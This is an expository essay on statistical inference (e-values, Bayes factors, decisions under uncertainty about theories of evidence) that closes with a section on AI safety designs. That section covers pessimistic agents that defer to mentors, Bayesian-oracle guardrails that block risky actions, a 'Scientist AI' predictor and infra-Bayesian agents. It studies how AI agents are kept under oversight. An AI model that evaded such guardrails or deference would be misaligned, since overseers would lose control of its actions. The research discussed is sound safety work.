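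The correction can also make real effects harder to detect. The guarantee still requires a correct model of the data, and the result can change if the analyst expresses the parameters differently. The method also does not apply directly to discrete data, such as the coin tosses.

### Error rates that are also posterior probabilities

In 1994, James Berger, Lawrence Brown and Robert Wolpert proposed a test whose reported error probability equals a posterior probability. They built on Jack Kiefer's idea of calculating error rates within groups of comparable results instead of over all results.

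The analyst pairs each result that favours bias with one that favours fairness, so that a biased coin gives the first result as often as a fair coin gives the second. Suppose the first result has probability 0.048 for a biased coin and 0.01 for a fair one, a likelihood ratio of 4.8. A fair coin then gives the second result with probability 0.048. When a fair coin gives either result, the analyst wrongly declares it biased 0.01/0.058 of the time, or 17%. This error rate equals the posterior probability that the coin is fair, given the first result and even prior odds. It depends only on the likelihood ratio, so it is the same under both stopping rules.

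Frequentists have to give up the p-values of 0.033 and 0.073, which both look like stronger evidence than 17%, and Bayesians get their own answer only if they start with even odds. The two sides of the pairing can also fail to match exactly. In twelve tosses, results of four heads or fewer favour bias and have a total probability of 0.84 if the coin is biased, but the remaining results have a total probability of only 0.81 if it is fair. The analyst then has to split some results at random and leave a few of the weakest undecided.

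A regulator can sometimes bound a posterior probability without specifying a prior. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that pays C for a drug trial and earns R if the drug is approved. The company runs the trial only if it expects to break even, so it must think the probability of approval is at least C/R. If the test passes an ineffective drug with probability at most τ, the probability that an approved drug is ineffective is at most τR/C.

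If a trial programme costs $50 million and two successful trials have the usual error rate of 0.025², or 0.000625, then at most 1.25% of approvals should be mistakes for a drug worth $1 billion. For a drug worth $100 billion, the formula gives 125%, which sets no limit. The result assumes that the companies' beliefs are correct or, in a version that needs no priors, that the companies as a group are not losing money.

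### Betting against a fair coin

E-values give both schools a number that stays valid however long the tossing goes on. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains them in terms of bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler in Dawid and Vovk's test bet on a 1/4 chance of heads, so each head multiplied the gambler's money by 1/2 and each tail by 3/2. If the coin is fair, these multipliers average 1 and the gambler expects to break even. The gambler turned £1 into £4.80, so the e-value against fairness is 4.8 under either stopping rule.

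The error guarantee follows from the fair price of the bet. If the coin is fair, a gambler who starts with £1 ends with £1 on average, and can never have less than nothing. The chance of ending with £20 or more is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above £1. Anyone who rejects fairness only when the e-value reaches 20 will wrongly reject at most 5% of fair coins.

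If a gambler starts with £1 and bets at fair odds on a fair coin, their expected money after each toss equals the money they had before it. No stopping rule that uses only the tosses so far can therefore raise their overall expectation above £1. This includes the rule of stopping as soon as they have £20. Since their expectation under that rule is at most £1, their chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Jean Ville proved this bound in 1939, and Savage relied on it when he answered Armitage.

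Polson and Zantedeschi simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin 10,000 times. Monitoring an e-value throughout led to a false rejection in 3.1% of the runs, while applying an ordinary 5% test at five points during each run led to one in 16.5%.

The figure of 4.8 is a Bayes factor. Any Bayes factor against a single exact hypothesis is an e-value if the analyst fixed the prior over alternatives in advance. The coin's other Bayes factors, 2.7 and 1.4, are also e-values. If the null hypothesis allows many values, the gambler must in effect bet against each of them at once and report the smallest winnings. An ordinary Bayes factor, which averages over those values, may not be an e-value.

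### What the guarantee costs

The protection against every stopping rule makes e-values less sensitive. With twelve planned tosses, the ordinary 5% test has a 39% chance of detecting a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. The e-value ends above 20 only if there is at most one head, which happens 16% of the time with this coin. Checking after every toss and stopping when the e-value reaches 20 raises the chance of detection to 21%. An owner who is sure of making exactly twelve tosses doesn't need the protection and loses sensitivity by using the e-value.

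An owner who can keep tossing the coin is better off. If the chance of heads is 1/4, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by an average of 0.131 per toss. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so reaching £20 at this rate takes about 23 tosses. Multiplying e-values also pools the evidence from separate studies. If a second owner of the same coin made the same bet and also got three heads in twelve tosses, the combined e-value would be 23.

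The gambler's winnings depend on the alternative they bet on. If the true chance of heads is 0.4, a bet on 1/4 shrinks by about 3% a toss in the long run, even though the coin favours tails. A bet on 0.4 would grow by 2% a toss and take about 149 tosses to reach £20. The gambler cannot wait until after the tosses to choose the alternative that fits best. With a fair coin and twelve tosses, doing so would appear to turn £1 into an average of £5.04, and the guarantee would be lost. Spreading the stake over several alternatives is safer, but each then receives only part of the money.

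A low e-value may also mean only that the bet was a bad one. A gambler who never stakes anything still has £1 at the end, however biased the coin is. A bet can also succeed without describing how the data arose. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing a random number generator by compressing its output with a program such as zip. Saving ten bits amounts to an e-value of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, against randomness, although nobody thinks zip generated the numbers.

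### From e-values to decisions

In Neyman's theory, the analyst has to choose the significance level without looking at the data. An owner with an e-value of 4.8 might prefer to report a rejection at the level the data support, which is 1/4.8, or 21%. In *Axioms for validity*, Koning (2026) proves that only one standard for the guarantee behind such a report meets three requirements. That standard, which e-values satisfy, is that the actual rate of false rejections at each reported level, divided by that level, must average no more than 1.

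Two of the three requirements are mild. Validity must depend only on how often the analyst reports each decision, and it must agree with the ordinary definition when the level is fixed. The third requirement is that a random choice between valid procedures must itself be valid, and a random choice between invalid procedures must be invalid.

P-values violate the last requirement. In Koning's example, one invalid p-value falls below 0.01 in 2% of cases when the null hypothesis is true, and another falls below 0.05 in 8% of cases. If a fair coin decides which one to report, the result is a valid p-value. A defender of p-values can reply that the whole procedure, including the coin toss, makes errors exactly as often as it should. The axioms therefore clarify the choice between p-values and e-values but don't settle it.

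E-values can also limit average losses. Peter Grünwald developed this use, and *The E-measure* (2026) describes his "E-posterior" as a collection of e-values covering the possible values of the unknown quantity. Suppose the coin's owner wants to lose no more than 1 on average per fair coin. They can take any action that would lose no more than the e-value if the coin were fair, because e-values average at most 1 for fair coins. Replacing a fair coin loses 4, which is less than the e-value of 4.8, so the owner may replace this coin. The limit holds even if the owner learned the cost of replacement only after the tosses.

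That allowance is generous, however. To keep the average loss per fair coin to 0.2, the owner would again need an e-value of 20. The limit also does not count the loss from keeping biased coins. Bayesians need no special theory to handle losses that depend on the data. But *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) points out that they have no limit on false rejections that holds for every prior.

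### Where the advisers still disagree

A procedure that meets one shared standard may fail the others. Polson and Zantedeschi compare four standards, including Wald's standard, validity at every stopping time, and interval coverage. For each pair, they construct a forecasting system that meets one standard and fails the other. Whoever is responsible for the decision still has to choose which guarantee matters, and Bayesians and frequentists will give different advice.

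A Bayesian and a frequentist who report the same interval can still respond differently to new information. Suppose both report that a coin's chance of heads is between about 0.08 and 0.53, then learn that the mint makes no coins with a chance below 0.2. The Bayesian rules out the values below 0.2 and raises the probability of the rest. The frequentist can cut off the bottom of the interval, but has no probability to redistribute.

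The advisers disagree more sharply when the e-value is 4.8, because both accept the number but recommend opposite acts. The Bayesian, starting from even prior odds, puts the probability that the coin is fair at 0.17 and recommends replacing it. The frequentist, who insists on a 5% guarantee, recommends keeping the coin until the e-value reaches 20. With the owner's losses, a Bayesian who started out 83% sure that the coin was fair would also wait for 20.

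## Choosing when the framework itself is uncertain

The coin's owner might try to settle the dispute by estimating how likely each adviser is to be right about evidence. An owner who is 60% confident in Bayesian inference and 40% confident in frequentist inference could weigh the two recommendations accordingly, much as people weigh rival priors. Philosophers have proposed several rules for acting under this kind of doubt, mostly for doubt between rival moral theories. The coin's owner faces meta-epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which theory of evidence or rational belief is correct. This case is harder because the owner would normally use such a theory to resolve doubts.

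### Weights that take a side

Frequentists don't assign probabilities to hypotheses, so they would reject the 60%. Bayesians would have trouble updating it, because they need the probability of the data under each theory, and neither theory predicts how often a coin lands heads. A significance test wouldn't work either, since nobody can say what results to expect if frequentism is true.

Even a track record in something like Dawid's forecasting contests, which looks more neutral, depends on how somebody chooses to score the contest and whether success at one kind of problem carries over to another. Theories of evidence disagree about that, so using a track record to choose between them is circular. This is a serious problem where outcomes never arrive, but it does little harm where they keep arriving. For example, a forecaster who has predicted the weather well for a thousand days is probably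 worth listening to about tomorrow's.

This dispute can arise even among Bayesians. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians hold that a person's evidence, or lack of it, largely dictates the prior. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to help distant strangers whom it will never observe. If they reason as it does, its decision to help is evidence that they will help in return. The agent gives up 2 units of value by helping and gets 10 back if the strangers do reason as it does. An objective Bayesian who treats the two possibilities evenly assigns each a probability of 1/2 and expects a net gain of 3. The agent's own prior that the strangers reason as it does is 1/10, so it expects a net loss of 1.

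If the agent averages the two results, it should help whenever the weight on objective Bayesianism is above 1/4. An objective Bayesian who again treats the possibilities evenly sets the weight at 1/2, so the agent should help. A subjective Bayesian may set it at 1/10, in which case the agent should refuse. In both cases, the average gives the same answer as the theory used to set the weight. The agent could put both priors in a credal set, but an objective Bayesian would say that one of them is a mistake.

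People can still find one theory more convincing than another without a theory of probability. It is harder to express that conviction as a number and use the number to decide how to act. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) mentions uncertainty about epistemology but sets it aside because a full treatment would need its own book. Applying rules for moral uncertainty to the coin therefore extends them beyond their original purpose.

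### Following the favoured theory

The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be correct. It doesn't require exact probabilities or a common scale for the theories. For example, an owner who is 60% confident in Bayesian inference follows the Bayesian adviser and replaces the coin.

But which theory is the favourite depends on how the owner divides them. If the 60% for Bayesianism is split into 30% for objective Bayesianism and 30% for subjective Bayesianism, frequentism becomes the favourite with 40% and the owner keeps the coin, even if both kinds of Bayesian would replace it. The owner can avoid this by adding up the support for each act instead of each theory. Replacing the coin then has the most support, with 60%.

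Neither version accounts for how much is at stake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone with 51% confidence in a theory on which one act is slightly better, and 49% in a theory on which the same act is enormously worse. Acting on the favoured theory means choosing that act, which seems reckless.

### Averaging across theories

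Many philosophers prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Someone using this method multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by their confidence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. This treats uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts, but it requires a common unit for the strength of reasons across all the theories.

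The Bayesian adviser reports an expected loss of 0.83 for keeping the coin and 0.69 for replacing it. The frequentist adviser, who uses the 5% rule with twelve planned tosses, reports only "do not reject", so the owner has no second set of losses to average with the first. The owner could invent a loss for breaking the 5% rule, but the choice would then depend on the invented number. With 60% confidence in the Bayesian adviser, the owner should replace the coin if that loss is below about 0.21 and keep it if the loss is higher.

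Frequentist decision theory does use losses, but it gives a separate figure for each kind of coin. If the owner replaced coins at three heads or fewer instead of two, the average loss would rise by about 0.21 per fair coin and fall by about 0.26 per coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. These figures are in the right units, but combining them requires a probability that the coin is fair, and a frequentist who supplied one would have conceded the argument.

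*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) recommends averaging across theories only "when it is possible to do so". *Moral Uncertainty* likewise sorts cases by how much the theories have in common. Some theories only rank options, and the 5% rule barely does even that. Others also measure the gaps between options, and some of these use units shared with other theories.

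### The Evidentialist's Wager

Averaging works better for rival decision theories, because they can agree about what is valuable. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, uses this to argue that people should often act on a theory they think is probably false.

In one example, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in box B if they expected the person to take only B, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends the act that is likely to cause the best outcome. The boxes are already packed, so taking both always saves one more life than taking only B. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. The expected number of lives saved is 9.9 if the person takes only B and 1.1 if they take both, so it favors taking only B.

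Both theories count lives, so their stakes can be compared. Taking only B is better by 8.8 lives on the evidential theory, while taking both boxes is better by 1 life on the causal theory. Someone with only 1% confidence in the evidential theory should take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is far less than 0.99 × 1. But other people, now or in the future, may face similar choices and reason similarly. Taking only B is evidence that they will do the same and save more lives. This raises the stakes on the evidential theory but not on the causal theory, because one person's choice doesn't affect the others'.

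Suppose your taking only B raises the probability that each of these people takes only B by one percentage point. Each person then adds 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes. With 1,025 such people, the stakes reach 99 lives, enough to outweigh 99% confidence in the causal theory. MacAskill and colleagues think the real number of people could be vastly larger, and cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. They conclude that an altruist who is unsure between the two theories should typically follow the evidential one.

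The argument works only if people should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging by imagining a book sent back from the year 10,000, which proves which theory is correct and costs $5 to read. By either theory's standard, paying and then choosing is worse than making the same choice for free. If people ought to do whatever the correct theory recommends, they shouldn't buy the book. But refusing to spend $5 when lives are at stake seems absurd, so the right choice must depend partly on the person's own doubt. This is persuasive, although MacAskill and colleagues still consider it an open question whether people ought to hedge.

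A critic can also object that some people may tend to choose the opposite of what the decision-maker chooses. If they outnumber those who tend to choose the same, taking only B is evidence of fewer lives saved overall. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the evidential theory would then recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be enormous, so the theory would still determine the decision. It would lose its influence only if the two groups were almost perfectly balanced, which would be a strange coincidence.

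More worryingly, the argument works even with very little confidence in the evidential theory. If the theory has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being correct, about 11 trillion similar people would be enough, roughly a thousandth of the 10¹⁶. In an infinite universe, on at least one account of how to compare infinite totals, any confidence above zero is enough. It is hard to trust a rule under which almost any theory can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. By the same reasoning, people should donate to whichever religion threatens the worst hell.

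The wager doesn't apply to the coin because, although the owner's advisers agree on how bad each mistake would be, only one of them will give an expected loss for this coin. Even the 1% in the wager is a probability that a theory is true, which a frequentist would refuse to give.

### Voting and bargaining

If the theories only rank the options, the owner can combine their rankings by vote. Under the Borda rule, an option gets one point for each rival it beats in a theory's ranking, and the owner weights those points by confidence in that theory. If the owner has 60% confidence in the Bayesian side, replacing the coin scores 0.6 and keeping it scores 0.4.

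Suppose the owner also has a pointless third option, which is to keep the coin and pay to have it polished. The Bayesian ranks replacing first, keeping second and polishing last. The frequentist ranks keeping first, polishing second and replacing last. Keeping now scores 1.4, replacing 1.2 and polishing 0.4, so adding the polishing option leads the owner to keep the coin. The owner could give near-duplicate options less weight, but would have to decide what counts as a duplicate.

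Voting can also go wrong over a series of decisions. Suppose the owner is equally confident in three theories and considers three proposals in turn. Each is a gain of 1 by two of the theories and a loss of 3 by the remaining one, which is different each time. A majority supports every proposal, yet adopting all three is a net loss of 1 by every theory. Gustafsson, who had earlier co-written a defence of following the favoured theory, shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that doing so can also lead to choices that are worse by every theory the person takes seriously. The problem extends to the Borda rule and several other methods that avoid comparing values between theories.

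Bargaining allows compromises that a simple vote would miss. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine that each moral theory has a representative, who controls a share of a person's resources equal to that person's confidence in the theory. Someone with 60% confidence in a theory that favours deworming charities and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens would split a donation 60 to 40, unless both representatives preferred another use of the money. Averaging the theories' valuations would usually send the whole donation to one charity.

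When the resources cannot be divided, the representatives hold a lottery for control of the decision, but they can make a deal beforehand. In one example, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other. Leaving both open saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Under the first theory, every animal is worth 1. Under the second, a giraffe is worth 1 and a canary a quarter. An even lottery over which shaft to block has an expected value of 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second, while leaving both open is worth 18 and 9. (Kaczmarek and colleagues print 16 and 8, which do not match the counts.) Both representatives therefore agree to leave the shafts open, although neither ranks that option first.

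Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among possible deals using John Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the representatives' gains over what happens without a deal. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal wins. Bargaining therefore needs no common scale, and a theory with higher stakes doesn't dominate the outcome because of them.

Bargaining still requires each theory to provide a measure of gains, however. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory handles ordinary uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and say they don't know how to do without this assumption. The 5% rule doesn't maximise expected utility. Even if it did, the two advisers would have nothing to trade, because one wants to replace the coin and the other wants to keep it. The owner is left with a 60–40 lottery or, in the version without randomising,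 with whichever act has the better odds, which is again the favourite.

More decisions would give the advisers something to trade. If one cares most about this coin and the other about a second coin, each can give way on the coin that matters less to them. But the result depends on whether the owner considers the coins together or separately, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any way of grouping decisions is likely to be arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest bargaining over every plan the person can decide on now. This is sensible for two coins, but less clearly so for a lifetime of decisions.

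### A regress of rules

An owner who doubts both theories of evidence will probably also doubt these rules for handling the doubt. Choosing between averaging and voting seems to require a higher rule, and choosing that rule requires another.

Philip Trammell showed that the regress can sometimes converge. Take the two Bayesian advisers from the start, whose figures put the expected loss from replacing the coin at 0.4 and 1.6. The owner trusts them equally but can't decide between a rule that takes the average, 1.0, and a cautious rule that goes halfway from the average to the worst figure, 1.3. Applying the same two rules to 1.0 and 1.3 gives 1.15 and 1.225. Each further step cuts the gap between the two results to a quarter of its previous size, and they converge on 1.2. For keeping the coin, the advisers' figures are 0.9 and 0.6, and the same process converges on 0.8. Keeping the coin therefore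 has the lower expected loss, so the owner should keep it and doesn't need to choose between the rules.

This works because each rule gives a figure strictly between the highest and lowest it receives. Suppose instead that, at every level, the owner has 99% confidence in averaging and 1% in a rule that counts only the worst figure. The worst-case rule gives 1.6 for replacement each time, and the average gradually rises towards it, so the worst-case rule eventually determines the result despite having only 1% of the owner's confidence. If the owner also gives some credence to a rule that counts only the best figure, the gap between the highest and lowest figures never closes.

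In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney considers Trammell's result important but too narrow to be a general solution. The result requires finitely many theories at each level, all of them complete and scoring every option on one shared scale. Many moral theories have no such scores, and neither does the 5% rule. Following the favoured theory is also not the kind of compromise the result requires.

Tarsney concludes that the regress has to stop. Suppose a rule applies only to people who accept it, or who have a higher rule telling them how to act on their doubts. A reasonable person can doubt the rules at every level, so no act would be permissible for them. That is absurd, so at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they believe it.

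Philosophers disagree about where to stop. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden stop at the lowest level. They hold that people ought to do what the correct moral theory requires, even if they have good reason to reject that theory. The equivalent advice for the coin is to follow the correct theory of evidence, which doesn't help an owner who doesn't know which theory is correct. Tarsney stops one level up. He holds that people should act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do, and he interprets this as maximising expected choiceworthiness.

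I find the argument for stopping somewhere convincing, but Tarsney's stopping place suits ethics better than statistics. He assumes that beliefs are probabilities, which is one of the things the owner's advisers dispute. He also needs a common scale, and would average over any doubt about it. An owner who thinks breaking the 5% rule is equally likely to count as a loss of 0.1 or 0.5 would then use the average, 0.3, and keep the coin. But no data support either number or the even odds.

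### Unanimity and the default

A person can avoid both the weights and the regress when the theories agree. Tarsney allows that they can choose an act without a higher rule if every theory they take seriously permits it. The owner would be in this position after three heads in forty tosses.

After three heads in twelve tosses, the two advisers don't agree on what to do, but the owner will still either keep the coin or replace it. A rule of acting only on agreement therefore needs a default for when there is none, and here the default determines the outcome. If the owner keeps the coin unless both advisers recommend replacing it, the coin stays, because the frequentist doesn't recommend replacement. A casino might instead replace every coin at the end of the day unless both advisers recommend keeping it. It would replace this one, because the Bayesian doesn't recommend keeping it.

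The bias grows as the owner consults more theories, because a change requires all of them to agree. If five theories would each independently support replacing a biased coin 80% of the time, all five would support it only about a third of the time. Adding a sceptical theory under which no evidence is ever good enough would prevent any change.

The default is often just existing practice. When the EOLIA trial tested early ECMO, conventional ventilation was the usual treatment, so a hospital that required both a significant result and a high probability of benefit before changing treatment would have stayed with ventilation. If early ECMO had been the usual treatment, the same hospital would have kept using it, since the trial gave neither frequentists nor Bayesians a reason to withdraw it.

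Bargaining has a similar bias, because nobody accepts a deal that is worse for them than no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for the no-deal outcome, including doing nothing, but find no obvious fact about what would happen if imaginary representatives failed to agree. If the no-deal outcome is keeping the coin, the frequentist can keep it by refusing every deal. If it is the 60–40 lottery, the coin will probably be given up.

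A default is easier to defend if the owner chose it for a reason both advisers accept, such as being easy to undo, than if the owner inherited it.

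## AI agents that act cautiously when their models disagree

An AI agent makes too many choices for a person to settle each one, so its designers have to decide in advance when it should hold back and when it should ask someone else. Several designs do this with tools that statisticians developed for making robust decisions, but each design relies on possibly false assumptions about the agent's models.

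### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised Bayesian agent with many world models, each predicting how the world will respond to the agent's actions. The agent ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the highest-ranked ones, stopping once their total weight exceeds a set share, β. It then applies the Γ-maximin rule to those models, choosing the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward.

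Suppose an agent has three models and must choose between two acts.

| World model | Weight | Value of risky act | Value of safe act |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | 0.90 | 10 | 1 |
| disastrous | 0.08 | −50 | 1 |
| neutral | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

Averaged over the models, the risky act is worth 5 and the safe act 1. An agent with β = 0.97 keeps the favourable and disastrous models, finds that the risky act's worst case is −50, and chooses the safe act. With β = 0.85, the favourable model alone reaches the cut-off, so the agent takes the risk. The choice depends on the prior as well as the cut-off. If the prior had led to weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, even the agent with β = 0.97 would have ignored the disastrous model.

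A pessimistic agent tends not to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible reward.

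Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before, such as a new kind of accident. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the act, is at most

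(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world model. The proof uses a twin of that model in which reward drops to zero forever once the event happens, and c is the twin's prior weight divided by w. Until the event happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative weights. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the set, any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor, even though nobody has described the event to it.

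The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping the probability below 1% takes a β of 0.99999. At β = 0.97 the formula gives a limit of 30, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor makes every choice, because the data from it would raise the true model's weight.

The theorem also requires the true world to be among the agent's models and the event to be fairly easy to compute from the agent's history. The agent's observed rewards must stay above some positive minimum, and the mentor's policy must be among those the agent considers. A class of models broad enough to plausibly include the true world is far too large to compute with. The protection also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent avoids causing an unprecedented cure as well as an unprecedented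 accident.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with the mentor from the same starting point. If the comparison started from wherever the agent happened to be, an agent that had already ruined its prospects would count as a success, because nobody could do better from there. The paper's agent has no prior. It asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and its total number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are permanent.

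The guarantee's main assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Someone has to define "similar", and the guarantee weakens quickly as situations vary in more ways. With ten dimensions of variation, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes roughly four million times as many steps.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Designers can also leave the agent as it is and check each action it proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this check to consulting a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is correct. The member with the correct theory could be outvoted, but if the committee acts on the highest risk any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the true risk.

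Because some theories are less credible than others, the method ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. The highest risk that any theory in the set assigns to an act is then never lower than that act's true risk.

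The proof uses the same kind of argument as the error guarantee for e-values. The true theory's posterior weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior weight. This is a frequentist guarantee for a Bayesian calculation, but it depends on the true theory's prior weight, which nobody knows.

Suppose the risky act has a 1% chance of causing harm under the favourable model, 60% under the disastrous one and 5% under the neutral one, and a guardrail blocks any act with a risk above 10%. The average risk is 5.8%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the act. A guardrail with α = 0.1 keeps only the favourable model and also allows it. If each model had a prior weight of 1/3, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.017. A guardrail with α that low keeps all three models and blocks the act.

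Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. The agent had to learn which of 1,024 reward patterns was the true one. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every act, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as using the average risk. Even in this small simulation, a 95% guarantee would need an α below 0.00005.

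The experiment also shows that limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one. With the limit set at 10%, explosions were common even under a guardrail that used the true reward pattern.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" to supply the risk estimates, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal case for it. Developers would train a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, and would never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. The guardrail blocks an act or withholds an answer that would raise the log-odds of harm too far above their level under abstention. In an example from *AI Safety*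 (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the system compares the predicted consequences with preset limits before deciding whether to allow it.

The 2026 theorem concerns the risk that the predictor itself underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Under the theorem, the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

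The safety case depends on both R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. These arguments are plausible but largely informal. The theorem also measures harm by the ideal posterior, so a predictor can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal and still count as safe.

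For disputed claims, the training data record only who said what. For example, "Torture is wrong" is recorded as something a particular person said, and people can accept that record whatever they think about moral truth. But this doesn't guarantee that the predictor will find the moral truth, and people still have to define harm.

### Planning without a complete model

The guarantees from Cohen and Hutter and from Bengio and colleagues require that one of the models the agent considers be correct. This condition is hard to meet when the agent's world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, requires less. Its hypotheses assign each act a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and a hypothesis is true if the actual probabilities always stay within those sets. "This machine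 pays out at least 70% of the time" can be true even if a hostile operator keeps changing the odds, provided they never fall below 70%. The agent values each act by the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the act's set.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure the agent's regret against the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. Over T rounds, their algorithm's regret is at most

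2TD + O + 2Tδ

D measures how much reward per round the agent may lose while it cannot yet tell its hypotheses apart. O limits how much the agent overestimates its rewards in total, and δ is the probability that the limits on its prediction errors fail. In one application, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A possible acts. The regret grows roughly as √(H²S³AT), so playing a hundred times as many episodes cuts the guaranteed average regret per episode to a tenth.

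The agent must know how outcomes translate into rewards, and at least one of its hypotheses must be true. A vague hypothesis can easily be true, but it guarantees little reward. If a single mistake could ruin every later episode, a true hypothesis would have to allow for that ruin from the start, so the guaranteed reward could be close to nothing. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

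Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the problem of the Γ-maximin agent who would pay a friend not to report whether two events matched. That agent had a ticket worth 0.5 and planned to swap it for a sure 0.4 after either report. An infra-Bayesian agent also counts what its plan would have earned under the other report. After a match, keeping the ticket is worth y/2 from this branch and (1 − y)/2 from the other, for a total of 0.5 whatever y is. Swapping is worth 0.2 from this branch, and the total can be as low as 0.25. The agent therefore keeps the ticket and has no reason to pay the friend.

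*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, built for simple problems. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms that paid out 70% and 30% of the time. In a risky world, the 70% arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not use such a probability.

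| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian's. That is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times, at an average loss of 0.4 each time. The infra-Bayesian agent also had an advantage because its designers had included the trap among its hypotheses.

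### Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

All these designs except the one by Plaut and colleagues need probabilities, and a designer working with a language model might simply ask the model for them. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer. They scored the models by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

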